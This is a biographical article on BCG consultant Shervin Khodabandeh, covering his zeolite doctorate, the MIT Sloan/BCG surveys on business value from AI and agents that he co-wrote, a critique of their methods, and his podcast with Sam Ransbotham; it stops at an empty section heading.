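# Shervin Khodabandeh: career at Boston Consulting Group, AI studies and podcast

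## From chemical engineering to BCG's AI practice

Shervin Khodabandeh is a management consultant who became a managing director and senior partner at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and co-led its artificial intelligence business in North America. Outside the firm, he is known for his work on how companies use AI. Since 2019 he has co-written studies on the subject for BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review, a management publication based at MIT's business school. In October 2020 he and Sam Ransbotham, a professor of analytics at Boston College, began hosting the podcast "Me, Myself, and AI". He also gave a TED talk, *Why people and AI make good business partners*, about how to redesign companies so that people and machines can learn from each other (Khodabandeh, 2022). The TED Tech podcast carried the talk in July 2022.

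### The firm and his rank in it

BCG sells advice, mostly to large organizations. Clients hire teams of its consultants to work on problems such as where to cut costs, how to enter a market and, increasingly, what to do about AI. At the end of a 2024 article by Khodabandeh and Ransbotham, BCG says it was founded in 1963 and describes its business as management consulting, technology and design, and corporate and digital ventures. So the firm also builds software and new businesses for clients.

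Khodabandeh's title, "managing director and senior partner", ranks above "managing director and partner" at BCG, but it does not mean that he runs the company. A single BCG leadership page lists at least eight people with the same title. Partners in a consulting firm bring in clients and answer to them for the work. Senior partners often also run a practice, an office or a region, and Khodabandeh's practice was AI.

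Khodabandeh co-led BCG's AI and data science practice in North America when it was called BCG GAMMA. GAMMA later became part of BCG X, which *Arun Ravindran*, BCG's profile of the unit's chief data scientist, calls the firm's "tech build and design business unit". Ravindran designs and delivers machine-learning models there for clients across industries. The author notes in Khodabandeh's 2024 and 2025 publications do not mention GAMMA, so they do not show when the merger happened.

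In a bonus episode of MIT Sloan Management Review's *Artificial Intelligence Podcasts With Jennifer Strong*, Khodabandeh described how an AI practice at a consulting firm divides its work. He cited BCG's 10/20/70 rule of thumb, under which 10% of the work is the AI itself, 20% is the underlying data and technology, and 70% is people, organization and ways of working. He offered no measurements to support the figures. By that rule, most of the job is changing how a client's staff work, which shows why a firm with its roots in strategy would see a place for itself in AI.

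### A doctorate on zeolites

In the same episode, Khodabandeh told Strong, an audio journalist, that he and Ransbotham both came from chemical engineering. He then asked Ransbotham, "Did you also do your Ph.D. in chemical engineering?" Ransbotham had not, but the "also" implies that Khodabandeh had. Khodabandeh did not name a university.

*Synthesis of Alkaline-earth Zeolites* (Khodabandeh, 1997) is a doctoral thesis in chemical engineering and chemistry, completed at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) under Mark E. Davis and George R. Gavalas. The BCG partner very probably wrote it, but no source found states this outright. The inference rests on the matching full name, field and degree, and the dates are compatible with his later career.

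Zeolites are crystals made mainly of aluminum, silicon and oxygen, with pores small enough to separate different molecules. The chemical and petroleum industries use them to exchange ions, separate mixtures and speed up reactions. By the 1990s chemists were making new zeolites by using complex organic molecules to direct how the crystals formed. Calcium zeolites had received much less attention. Of the roughly 50 natural zeolites then known, more than 20% had not been synthesized and another 10% were extremely difficult to make. The vast majority of these were rich in calcium, though they form readily in nature when volcanic glass alters.

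Khodabandeh first imitated nature by reacting perlite, a volcanic glass, with solutions containing calcium. This produced synthetic versions of three calcium zeolites: gismondine, heulandite and epistilbite. He observed that heulandite formed through a short-lived intermediate that closely resembled a synthetic material called zeolite P1. That suggested a better route, making P1 from pure ingredients and then converting it by heating it in a solution of the desired metal. The thesis gives procedures for making five zeolites this way. The outcome depended on the ratio of silicon to aluminum in the P1, the contents of the solution, and whether he added seed crystals.

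The work also led to a patent by Davis and Khodabandeh, *Synthesis of zeolites by hydrothermal reaction of zeolite P1*, which is owned by Caltech and based on a provisional application from November 1995. The metal used largely determines the product. Calcium can give heulandite, strontium gives brewsterite, and barium gives harmotome. The P1 has to contain at least about three silicon atoms for every aluminum atom, and the inventors also had to work out new recipes for making it.

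They argued for the method partly because it was fast, reporting good results after about 7 to 24 days, usually at 170 to 275 °C. In 1981, the chemist Wirsching had needed around 80 days to make heulandite from volcanic glass. The only other published route, from 1960, required pressures of at least 15,000 pounds per square inch. They knew of no earlier laboratory synthesis of brewsterite. Natural heulandite is contaminated with iron and titanium, which limits its value as a catalyst. They thought a synthetic version without these impurities might help industry turn 1-butene into isobutene, an ingredient of a gasoline additive that raises octane.

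### The years before the AI role

Searches turned up little about how Khodabandeh moved from this bench chemistry to consulting, and no reliable source for any employer before BCG, the year he joined the firm, or the dates of his promotions.

The closest thing to a date is the "over 20 years of experience driving business impact from AI and digital" listed for Khodabandeh in the author note to *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025), a study he co-wrote. Counted back from November 2025, that experience began no later than 2005, at most eight years after the Caltech thesis. Some of it may have been outside BCG, and "digital" could include much work that nobody at the time would have called AI.

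There is no reliable list of the industries he has advised either. In the episode with Strong, he mentioned his work with "my clients" without naming any. His articles name many companies, but these are not necessarily clients. In 2024, for example, he and Ransbotham wrote about a sound-recognition algorithm at Porsche and a career program at Delta Air Lines. They were retelling stories from their podcast, and nothing there indicates that either company was his client.

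### Co-leading AI in North America

Khodabandeh was a coleader of BCG's AI practice in North America by 2019. He told Strong that he and Ransbotham began their first series of reports together that year.

In a trailer that MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG released for the podcast's third season, Khodabandeh introduced himself as senior partner and co-leader of the practice. The trailer announces a premiere on October 19 without giving the year, but it was almost certainly 2021. According to The Heights' *Me, Myself, and AI* (2023), a January 2023 article in Boston College's student newspaper, the podcast released its first episodes in October 2020 and had reached its fifth season by the time of the article. The article still describes Khodabandeh as co-leader of the North American practice.

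His shorter byline on the 2024 article lists him as a managing director and senior partner in Los Angeles and doesn't mention a role in AI. This is weak evidence of any change, since bylines often leave out a person's second title. In March 2025 someone at the firm described him as "one of the leaders of our AI business". In November 2025 the author note to the study by Ransbotham and colleagues again gave a more exact title, "the coleader of its AI business in North America". "Practice" had become "business" by then, but nothing suggests that his job had changed.

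The stronger claim that Khodabandeh co-led BCG X in North America is poorly supported, since no source found puts him in that post. The same author note lists Sesh Iyer, another of the study's authors, as North America chair of BCG X. BCG had used that title for Iyer a month earlier, when it published an interview with Iyer (2025) in *Fortune Favors the Bold*. An undated BCG leadership page lists Tristan Hoag, a partner in Chicago, as North America cochair. That title implies at least one other cochair. Iyer is the obvious candidate, but this is uncertain without a date for the page.

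The claim that Khodabandeh was co-head of BCG X in North America probably came from combining two facts in the November 2025 note, that he co-led the AI business in North America and that he was "a leader in BCG X". Co-heading BCG X there would be a different and larger job, because BCG X covers technology building and design in general, and AI is only part of that.

### His position since December 2025

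The last dated evidence of Khodabandeh's position is a commentary that Fortune published on December 12, 2025, about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps of a task with little human direction. *Leading the agentic enterprise* (Candelon, Das and colleagues, 2025) has five authors, including Khodabandeh, and its biographical note lists him as a managing director and senior partner at BCG. There is some reason to think the note was current, since it also records that the lead author, François Candelon, had left BCG, where he was global director of its research institute, and become a partner at the private equity firm Seven2. BCG promoted the commentary on its website as the work of "BCG's Sesh Iyer and Shervin Khodabandeh" (BCG, *Leading the Agentic Enterprise*, 2025).

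The available record ends there. Fortune's contributor page for him, *Shervin Khodabandeh*, listed six commentaries in August 2026, dating from June 2021 to December 2025. He wrote all six with co-authors, including Candelon each time. At roughly one commentary a year, an eight-month gap is not unusual.

In June 2026, a BCG page of AI leaders listed four people under global leadership, and Khodabandeh was not among them. His known role was regional, so his absence is weak evidence that he no longer held it. The sources consulted do not report that he left BCG or confirm that he was still there in late 2026.

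## The 2019 and 2020 studies of why few companies gain from AI

Khodabandeh joined a research series that was already two years old. MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG ran their first annual survey on AI in spring 2017, and Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues published the results that September in *Reshaping Business With Artificial Intelligence*. The survey found that almost 85% of executives expected AI to give their company a competitive advantage, but only about one company in 20 used it extensively. The BCG authors were Philipp Gerbert and Martin Reeves, who also worked on the second report with their colleague Michael Spira (Ransbotham, Gerbert and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in Business Gets Real*, 2018).

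Khodabandeh's name first appears on the third report, in October 2019. This fits his account in the episode with Strong, where he said that he and Ransbotham first officially met that year (MIT Sloan Management Review). The Heights, however, wrote in 2023 that the two had collaborated for six years before they turned to podcasting. The podcast began in 2020, so that would date their first work together to 2014, three years before the series of reports began. The reporter may have counted from the first survey, in spring 2017, to the date of the article, which is nearly six years.

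### What successful companies did differently in 2019

For *Winning With AI*, Ransbotham, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2019) surveyed 2,555 people from 29 industries and 97 countries and interviewed 17 executives who led AI work at large organizations. They sorted companies into the four groups from the 2017 report by how well they understood AI and how far they had adopted it.

| Group | Understanding and use of AI | 2017 | 2019 |
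|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneers | Understand AI and have adopted it | 19% | 20% |
| Investigators | Understand AI but have gone no further than pilots | 32% | 30% |
| Experimenters | Pilot or use AI without understanding it deeply | 13% | 18% |
| Passives | Have not adopted AI and understand little about it | 36% | 32% |

Seven in ten companies reported little or no effect from AI. Nine in ten had invested in it, but fewer than two in five of those had seen any business gain in the previous three years. Among companies that had invested heavily, three in five had seen a gain. Even among Pioneers, 30% had not yet seen a return.

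The authors blamed organization more than technology. They distinguished between producing AI, which means gathering data and building models, and consuming it, which means getting people in the business to use the results. Many companies neglected the second part. At Siemens, for example, software that compares suppliers' bids, some thousands of pages long, sped up the process by 20% to 30%, but staff began using it in practice only after several attempts and repeated work with them. In the study's announcement, Khodabandeh said that "technology and algorithms are not enough" and that building AI into a company's strategy and core processes is often much harder than the technology (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019).

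The survey linked several other habits to success:

- **Connecting AI to wider digital plans.** Companies that did this were 20 percentage points more likely to have cut costs or raised revenue with AI.
- **Aiming for revenue.** Some 53% of Pioneers used AI to raise revenue, against 24% of Experimenters. Deutsche Bank used it to tell German customers whether they would get a loan before they applied, and lending on that product rose at least tenfold in eight months.
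- **Taking risks.** Half of the companies that invested in high-risk projects had seen value, against 23% of those that stuck mainly to low-risk ones.
- **Retraining staff.** Among companies that struggled to hire or keep AI specialists, 59% of those that retrained their workers reported an impact, against 19% of those that did not.

Companies reported value from AI in 17% of cases when the chief information officer ran the work, 34% when the CEO did, and 37% when another top executive did. The authors thought that companies which hand AI to the IT department often treat it as an ordinary software purchase and change too little else. They did not conclude that information officers are worse leaders. They also warned that their findings were not a step-by-step guide, and that a big, risky project is not necessarily the right first move.

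### The one company in ten

The next report, *Expanding AI's Impact With Organizational Learning*, had six authors, four of them from BCG (Ransbotham, Khodabandeh and colleagues, 2020). They surveyed more than 3,000 people in 29 industries and 112 countries in the spring of 2020, and interviewed 17 academics and executives. This time they asked whether AI had brought "significant financial benefits", not just whether it had made any difference. They defined these benefits as added yearly revenue or savings above a threshold that depended on the company's size.

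The threshold was $100 million for companies with more than $10 billion in revenue, $20 million for those between $500 million and $10 billion, $10 million for those between $100 million and $500 million, and $5 million for smaller companies. The thresholds were uneven relative to revenue, since a company with $9 billion in revenue needed a gain of about 0.2% of revenue, while one with $100 million needed 10%. The authors reported that their conclusions did not depend on the exact thresholds.

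About 10% of companies gained significant financial benefits from AI, although 57% were piloting or using it, 59% had an AI strategy, and 70% said they understood how AI could create value for them.

### Organizational learning with AI

The authors' explanation was that the successful companies had learned how to learn with AI. By "organizational learning" they meant that people and AI systems keep learning from each other, while the company changes its processes in response. The learning can happen in three ways:

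- **AI learns from people.** At the delivery company DHL, a camera system judges which pallets workers can stack, and experienced staff correct its mistakes.
- **People learn from AI.** The ride-hailing company Lyft had been matching drivers and riders to maximize revenue. Its data scientists tried other goals and discovered that it earned more by maximizing the share of people who opened the app and then ordered a ride.
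- **AI learns by itself, in a system that people designed.** Porsche's sound-recognition system taught itself to hear defects in car parts once engineers had supplied the results of quality checks.

Companies that used only one of these methods had about a 6% chance of a significant gain. Those that used all three were five times as likely to succeed.

The report also described five ways to divide work between people and AI, all used at Repsol, a Spanish energy company. AI can decide and act alone, such as by sending personal offers to customers at service stations. It can make a decision that people carry out, such as which offshore equipment needs a maintenance review. It can recommend a plan for blending crude oil and leave the choice to engineers. It can supply forecasts that managers use to plan hiring. People can also propose a change to an oil well and have AI simulate the consequences.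 Companies that were good at all five were six times as likely to make significant gains as those good at only one or two.

They argued that companies should also switch between these arrangements when conditions change. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, shoppers' habits changed suddenly, so Walmart's managers rejected many more of its AI system's stocking recommendations. The company retrained the system on the new data and the managers' comments, and the managers could then rely on it more again (Kahn, *Why do so few businesses see financial gains from using A.I.?*, 2020).

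Small companies were a partial exception. They got most of their benefits from letting AI decide and act alone, perhaps because their organizations are less complex.

When the report came out, Khodabandeh said that the most important driver of value "is not algorithms, nor technology — it is the human in the equation" (BCG, *A Mere 10% of Organizations Achieve Significant Financial Benefits With AI*, 2020). He told Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, that companies were wrong to compare AI with the business-management software they had installed in the 1990s. That software pushed companies toward similar processes, whereas an AI solution built for one company would not carry over to another, even in the same industry. He was already using the 10/20/70 rule to make the point.

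### How the chances rose

To measure what each practice added, Ransbotham and colleagues first used machine learning to reduce the answers to more than 100 survey questions to seven activities. They then used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome varies with several factors. They present the results in four stages, each building on the last.

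| What the company does | Chance of a significant gain | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Tries AI in a few targeted areas | 2% | |
| Adds the right data, technology, skills and strategy | 21% | 19 points |
| Builds AI into its processes and gets people to use it | 39% | 18 points |
| Adds organizational learning | 73% | 34 points |

The increases are in percentage points, but BCG gave them as plain percentages in its press release and wrote that companies doing all of this were "73% more likely" to achieve significant impact. That greatly understates the result, because raising a 2% chance by 73% would bring it to only about 3.5%, whereas 73% is more than 36 times 2%.

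Organizational learning adds the most percentage points, but the basics raise the odds most, and logistic regression works with odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The basics raise the chance from 2% to 21%, which multiplies the odds by about 13. The next stage multiplies them by 2.4, and organizational learning by 4.2. The authors were still right that the basics are not enough, since a company that stops there has only about a one-in-five chance.

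The 73% figure also applies to few companies. If only 10% of companies made significant gains, the group with a 73% success rate made up at most about 14% of the sample, even if no company outside it succeeded.

### How far to trust the results

The biggest weakness is that the same managers reported both how much their company had gained from AI and how well it learned with AI. A manager pleased with a project may rate both highly, which would produce a link even if the learning had contributed nothing. The study does not describe checking the answers against company accounts. The researchers also used the same answers to choose the seven activities and to estimate their effects, and the study mentions no test on fresh data. This can make a relationship look stronger than it is.

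The respondents may not have been typical either. In 2017 and 2018 they included readers of MIT Sloan Management Review and "other interested parties", according to Ransbotham and colleagues. People who read about AI in management are probably keener on it than most. The method notes for 2019 and 2020 do not explain how the researchers found their respondents.

Even an accurate survey of this kind would not show what caused the gains. A company that profits from AI has more money and more reason to reorganize around it, and good management could produce both the profits and the learning. The 2020 study acknowledged part of this, stating that change does not create value by itself. In 2024, *Learning to Manage Uncertainty, With AI*, from the same series in MIT Sloan Management Review, reported that using AI can also improve how an organization learns.

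BCG also had a commercial interest in the answer. It sells help with reorganizing companies around AI, and its AI unit had more than 900 data scientists and engineers in 2020. In an article about the study on its website, BCG wrote that organizational learning "gives companies a 73% chance" of financial benefits, which presents a correlation as cause and effect.

The reports have some points in their favor. BCG's consultants did not write them alone, since the lead author, Ransbotham, is a university professor and another author, David Kiron, was an editor at MIT Sloan Management Review. The interviews show how learning with AI can work in practice, although most of the interviewees were running AI programs and had reason to speak well of them. The 2019 study also found that only 12% of companies that relied mainly on outsourcing reported value from AI, an awkward result for a firm that sells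 outside help. Advice on how to reorganize is not outsourcing, but BCG also builds AI systems for clients.

### Adoption and returns since then

Both surveys came before ChatGPT. Far more companies use AI today, though estimates vary with the question asked. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. Payment records from Ramp, a financial technology company, show that 55.9% of the US businesses in its sample paid for AI in September (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*).

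Returns have grown more slowly, at least by McKinsey's count. Only 37% of companies in its survey had seen AI affect their profits (Estrada, *The companies getting the most from AI*, 2026), almost the same share as in 2025 (Bada, *L'investissement IA grimpe, l'impact sur les profits fait du surplace, selon McKinsey*, 2026). This figure is not directly comparable to the 10% from 2020, because the 2020 study counted only large gains. The three in ten companies that reported more than minimal impact in 2019 are a closer comparison, though still a rough one.

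BCG's own recent figures are more positive. In September 2025 it reported that 5% of companies were getting substantial value from AI and 60% had minimal gains (BCG). A year later it reported that almost half were generating value (BCG, *AI Is Starting to Pay Off*, 2026).

Economists who drew more representative samples found less benefit from AI. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years (*Firm Data on AI*, 2026). Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) did find productivity gains in a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, though the gains varied in size by industry.

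BCG still explains disappointing returns much as Khodabandeh and his co-authors did. When it asked 152 CEOs in 2026 what kept AI from producing value at scale, 55% cited a failure to redesign work and incentives, and 49% cited gaps in technology or data (BCG, *CEOs Are Starting to See Value from AI*). That six-point difference is small for so few respondents.

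## The later studies: workers, performance measures, uncertainty and AI agents

MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG continued their yearly survey after 2020, and Khodabandeh co-wrote the next five reports, which made seven in a row with those of 2019 and 2020. Only he and David Kiron co-wrote all five later reports. Ransbotham was lead author of four of them, and BCG sponsored the research.

| Published | Subject | Survey responses | Interviews |
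|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Team and company culture | 2,197 | 18 |
| November 2022 | What workers gain from AI | 1,741 | 17 |
| February 2024 | Performance measures | 3,043 | 17 |
| November 2024 | Uncertainty | 3,467 | 9 |
| November 2025 | AI agents | 2,102 | 11 |

Searches found no report for 2026, although four of these five came out in November. In April 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review was still offering the 2025 edition in its online shop.

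*The Cultural Benefits of Artificial Intelligence in the Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Candelon and colleagues, 2021), published in November 2021, lists Khodabandeh in its author notes as North American coleader of BCG GAMMA, "BCG's AI practice". A year later, the notes in *Achieving Individual — and Organizational — Value With AI* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2022) list him as North American coleader of "GAMMA, a part of BCG X". BCG seems to have moved GAMMA into BCG X between the two reports.

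### What teams and workers gain

The earlier studies examined which companies profit from AI. In 2021, only 11% of organizations reported substantial financial benefits from AI, about the same share as the year before. Ransbotham and colleagues turned to how AI affects the culture of teams that use it, including their morale and how well they learn and work together.

Among respondents who had taken part in an AI project, 58% said it had made their team both more efficient and better at making decisions. Most of this group also saw the culture improve: 87% reported better collective learning, 79% better morale, 78% better collaboration and 65% clearer roles. Another 17% of respondents had seen no gain in efficiency or decision-making, and only 21% of them reported better morale.

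The authors saw in these figures a loop in which trust gets a team to use AI, the AI makes the team more effective, and that success strengthens the culture. A simpler reading is that people are happier on projects that succeed.

The study's main example was Pernod Ricard, a wine and spirits company that built a system to recommend which stores its salespeople should visit. The company expected the sales staff to resist, so its managers involved respected salespeople in the design and explained the reasons for each recommendation. One salesperson told the chief digital officer that he trusted the 20 stores the system recommended for the week and would add some of his own, because he had information the system lacked.

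The 2022 study moved from teams to individuals and examined the common suspicion that companies gain from AI at their workers' expense. It drew on self-determination theory, a psychological theory that people need to feel competent, have some control over what they do, and feel connected to others. Ransbotham and colleagues argued that workers get value from AI when it serves those needs.

At Land O'Lakes, an American farming cooperative, AI recommends where to plant which seed and when to apply nitrogen, and the farmer decides. The cooperative's technology chief described the farmers as "making decisions rather than following a recipe".

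In the survey, 64% of respondents said they personally got at least moderate value from AI, and only 8% were less satisfied with their jobs because of it. Organizations whose employees got value were 5.9 times as likely to make significant financial gains as those whose employees did not.

In the breakdown of these figures, 37% of respondents said that both they and their organization got at least moderate value from AI, 26% said that only they did, and 30% said that neither did. That leaves about 7% who said that only their organization did. So companies seldom gained unless their workers did too, but about four in ten of the respondents who gained personally saw little or no benefit to the company. The gap has lasted. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's yearly survey, reported that organizations were still trying to capture more of the value their workers get from using AI individually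 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026).

However, these "workers" were mostly managers. The sample is described as 1,741 managers, so the survey cannot show how a warehouse or call-center employee feels about AI.

BCG (2022) also overstated one of the findings when it wrote in its announcement that 60% of employees view AI as "a coworker and not a job threat". The 60% felt that AI tools were like a coworker, but a person can feel that and still fear for their job.

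Two-thirds of respondents first said they used AI little or not at all at work. When the researchers named specific types of business software that contain AI, 43% of those people said they used such software at least sometimes. The results of any survey of AI adoption therefore depend partly on whether people recognize that the software they use contains AI.

People whose employers required them to use AI were three times as likely as others to use it regularly, a larger effect than trust had. People who could override the AI were about twice as likely to use it regularly as those who could not. The authors advised employers to require AI use if necessary, but to leave workers a real choice about whether to follow its recommendations.

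### Using AI to choose what to measure

Key performance indicators, or KPIs, are measures, such as sales growth or customer satisfaction, that a company uses to judge whether it is meeting its goals. The 2021 study had already described how the broadcaster CBS gave its AI team 50 years of KPIs and audience research and asked whether the company was using the right measures to predict a hit show. The analysis confirmed two of CBS's measures and added two more.

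*The Future of Strategic Measurement* (Schrage, Kiron and colleagues, 2024) is a full report on this subject. Michael Schrage, a research fellow at MIT's business school, replaced Ransbotham as lead author. The report uses a survey from spring 2023. An earlier article by the same five authors, *Improve Key Performance Indicators With AI*, used the same responses, so it is not separate evidence.

Six in ten respondents said their organizations were trying to improve their KPIs, but only 34% used AI to create new ones. Of those that did, nine in ten said their KPIs had improved. Only 34% of the companies that created KPIs with AI reported a greater financial benefit, but that was about three times the share among the other companies (11%).

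The online furniture retailer Wayfair used to count a lost sale whenever a customer decided against a product, such as a particular sofa. It then found that in 50% to 60% of these cases the customer had bought something else in the same category. Wayfair now also measures how many sales it keeps within a category when prices change, which helps it recommend alternatives. Schrage and colleagues credit AI with the discovery, though an ordinary analysis of sales records might have revealed it too.

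The shipping company Maersk is a better example of what AI can add. Its managers had to decide whether to judge ports by how fast they loaded ships and trucks or by whether the ships and trucks left on time. Maersk modeled the effects of both across its network and found that on-time departures were the better measure because they prevented bottlenecks further along, even though they made less use of loading equipment.

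Both companies had been trying to improve a measure that no longer matched what they wanted. The authors relate this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They recommend that companies keep revising their measures and hold someone responsible for the quality of the measures as well as for the results. This helps when a measure is outdated, but it helps less when employees game the measure that decides their bonus, since they can learn to game the new one too.

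### Learning and uncertainty

*Learning to Manage Uncertainty, With AI*, the November 2024 report, returned to the 2020 idea that companies profit when people and AI learn from each other. It examined whether such learning also helps a company cope with sudden changes in technology, regulation and staff.

Respondents rated nine statements about their organization. Five concerned learning in general, such as whether it tolerates failed experiments, and four concerned learning with AI. Only 15% of organizations scored high on both, and the authors named these "Augmented Learners". Another 59% scored low on both. MIT Sloan Management Review gives these results for how many felt prepared for each kind of disruption:

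| Disruption | Low on both kinds of learning | High on both |
|---|---|---|
| Employees leaving with their knowledge | 39% | 83% |
| New technology | 49% | 86% |
| Regulation | 48% | 79% |

The Estée Lauder Companies use AI to spot changes in taste, which can now happen within a week. If peach becomes fashionable, the cosmetics company searches more than 20 brands for existing products that match and repackages them for the trend. This is a convincing use of AI, but changes in fashion are not among the three disruptions in the table.

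The survey measured managers' confidence, not how their companies performed in a disruption. Managers at companies that combine both kinds of learning were about 60% to 80% more likely to feel ready for new technology or regulation. BCG (2024) made a broader claim in the headline of its press release, describing these companies as "up to 80% more effective" at managing uncertainty.

In Hunter's *Tech to Help Better Manage Uncertainty*, Khodabandeh connected the report to the 2020 finding that linked "superior learning capabilities" to financial gains from AI.

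### How many companies use AI agents

The earlier studies treated AI mainly as something people consult or put to work. The 2025 report, *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, covers agentic AI, which Ransbotham and colleagues define as able to plan, act and learn on its own. About 76% of respondents saw it as more like a coworker than a tool. The 2022 figure was 60%, but that question was about AI tools in general.

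In the spring 2025 survey, 35% of organizations had adopted agentic AI and another 44% planned to deploy it soon. It is less clear what counts as adoption. In one press release, BCG (2025) described the 35% both as companies that "have begun using" agents and as companies "already exploring" them. MIT Sloan's *How to navigate the age of agentic AI* describes the same companies as "already deploying" them. The report sorts companies into five groups: no plans, plans, pilots, some adoption and extensive adoption. The 35% probably covers the last three.

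Software suppliers also raise the number by adding agents to products that companies already have, which gives companies access to agents without their having decided to hand work to them. Chevron's data chief said the company had standardized on one supplier's platform, so more than half its workforce had access to AI tools and, by extension, to agents.

The closest outside comparison is a survey by McKinsey, which is independent of BCG but sells similar advice. Tinkoff and colleagues asked about "scaling" agents, a stricter test than trying them. In 2025, 27% of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents, as did 22% of those from smaller organizations. Both figures are below BCG's 35%, as expected if that number includes pilots. By August 2026 the share had risen to 40% at large organizations but was still 22% at smaller ones. The 44%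 who planned to deploy agents "soon" may have started pilots since, but there is no sign that organizations in general have moved quickly to use them at scale.

The authors also state that companies have adopted agents faster than generative AI, which produces text and images, but their own figures suggest the opposite. Agents reached 35% adoption in two years, while generative AI reached 70% in three. The 2024 survey had already found generative AI in pilots or use at more than 54% of organizations, less than two years after many of the tools first appeared.

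BCG's *When AI Becomes a Colleague* (2025), a short brief on the study, reports that nearly half of companies said they lacked a strategy for AI agents.

### Four choices for managers

The paper's main argument is that a company owns an AI agent like a piece of equipment but has to supervise it like an employee. So neither its usual rules for machines nor those for staff fit agents well, and managers face four choices.

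Organizations that use AI agents must decide how tightly to standardize the work. Machines repeat a task cheaply at any volume, people improvise, and agents fall in between. A rigid process makes agents efficient but can stop them from handling unusual cases. Goodwill, which resells donated goods, is piloting AI to sort donations. Such a system has to distinguish cashmere from a wool blend and detect signs of wear, even though every delivery is different.

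Companies also have to decide when to invest, and how much. A company that starts early gains experience but may buy technology that soon goes out of date. At Chevron, for example, new versions of models arrive every couple of months. Agents are also hard to value, because they become less accurate as conditions change but can improve when a company trains them on its own data. Separate small tools cost less at first, but a company can end up with many that do not work together. Capital One instead built a single platform that supports dozens of uses.

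The third choice is how closely to supervise agents, since constant checking uses up the time they save.

Finally, managers can fit agents into existing processes or redesign the processes around them. Khodabandeh favored redesign in BCG's press release, saying that the successful organizations will "reimagine their processes and not just force-fit agentic AI into existing ones". The report he co-wrote is more cautious, warning that the technology may change before a long redesign is finished and that a company may do better to make small improvements and wait for a more stable platform. Goodwill, for example, is still focusing on better sorting while it considers rebuilding its whole supply chain.

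Among companies that already use agents extensively, 66% expect a different operating model, compared with 42% of companies with no plans for agents. About 45% of the extensive users expect fewer layers of middle management, and 29% expect to hire fewer entry-level staff. In the same group, 95% of respondents said AI had improved their job satisfaction, though the survey could not include people these companies never hired.

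The respondents also expected AI to be able to do 46% of their own tasks within three years. The executives in *Firm Data on AI*, a 2026 survey by economists, expected far smaller effects on their firms over a similar period: a 1.4% rise in productivity and a 0.7% cut in jobs. Both forecasts can come true, because firms do not always use AI for the tasks it can do. But the economists' figures are a better guide to what firms are planning for. The executives they surveyed were using AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

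### Oversight and accountability

In 2025, 10% of respondents said that AI systems had decision-making authority in their organization, and 35% expected them to have it within three years. Ransbotham and colleagues call this growth of 250%. That is correct for the share of respondents, but it does not measure how much authority the systems will have. About two-thirds of respondents did not expect AI to have such authority by 2028.

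For now, companies mostly keep a person in charge. Among extensive users of agents, 79% were investing in AI that supplies insights to a human decision-maker, and 54% in AI that decides and acts alone. Chandra Kapireddy, who formerly led generative AI at Truist Bank, said he knew of no case in financial services where AI affected decisions about customers without a human involved. The bank did use systems without human review for low-risk work.

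The authors recommend this approach generally, with the amount of human control depending on the risk. They want technology, personnel and business departments to regularly renegotiate what each agent may decide. They also advise companies to set up central controls before releasing autonomous agents. The software company SAP did this with a hub that connects its applications to different language models and applies the same security, privacy and compliance rules to all of them.

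Another proposal is a personnel department for AI agents, which would test new ones, review their accuracy and bias, retrain them and eventually retire them. This is sensible because someone has to notice when an agent's work gets worse.

Oversight becomes harder when agents interact with each other. Among extensive users, 52% let their agents interact internally without human involvement, and 27% let them do so with agents from other organizations. No single company controls both sides of an interaction between organizations, and the recommendations mainly concern a company's own agents.

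The report is weakest on who is accountable for a bad decision. It tells companies to clarify decision rights, but also describes leading companies as building structures for "permanent ambiguity about who or what is responsible for making decisions". A company can vary an agent's freedom with the risk and still name one person accountable for what it does. The authors assign the job of looking after agents, but don't say who is accountable when an agent wrongly refuses a customer or pays the wrong supplier. At every stage of adoption, from no plans to extensive use, fewer than four in ten respondents said that AI increased human accountability for decisions.

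## Co-hosting "Me, Myself, and AI", 2020 to 2025

The interviews for the yearly studies produced far more material than the reports could use. Ransbotham told Strong in MIT Sloan Management Review's bonus episode that an executive might tell ten good stories, but only one would fit that year's theme and end up as a sentence or two in print. Allison Ryder, who became the show's producer, suggested recording the conversations so that people could hear the rest. Ransbotham calls the podcast "a bit of a COVID baby", and its first two episodes came out in October 2020.

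The podcast and the studies drew on some of the same organizations. First-season guests came from DHL, Porsche and Walmart, which also supplied examples for the 2020 study. In spring 2025 the hosts interviewed executives from Goodwill, Truist and SAP, and all three organizations appeared in the November 2025 study of AI agents.

Ransbotham told The Heights that the hosts mostly avoided pure technology companies in favor of guests who used AI and probably shared listeners' problems. They also looked for stories that would stay relevant beyond the week's news. Most guests came to explain something that had worked, and companies with failed projects have little reason to send anyone. The podcast, which BCG co-produced, is therefore useful for finding examples but unreliable for judging how often AI projects succeed.

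### Two hosts and no rehearsal

Khodabandeh told Strong that the hosts read up on each guest but did not send questions in advance. He thought people said things in free conversation that they would not say in a structured interview. Ransbotham prepared a script, but he told The Heights that "we never follow it". Khodabandeh once forgot to press the record button.

Episodes in spring 2025 ran for about half an hour. After the main conversation, one host asked five quick questions, such as what people most misunderstand about AI and when there is too much of it. In later seasons, the two hosts then discussed the interview without the guest. Khodabandeh gave many of his opinions in these discussions, since he was often asking the questions during the interviews. His remarks were impromptu, so they are weaker evidence of a settled position than his written work.

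Ransbotham said the partnership worked partly because Khodabandeh "sees a lot of what is going on within companies". Khodabandeh drew on BCG's research and his work with clients, while Ransbotham drew on his teaching and often questioned advice that sounded too easy. They worked together remotely for years and had made about 60 episodes by the time they first met in person, at a World Bank event in the winter of 2023–24 or shortly before.

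### What the 10/20/70 rule would mean for a budget

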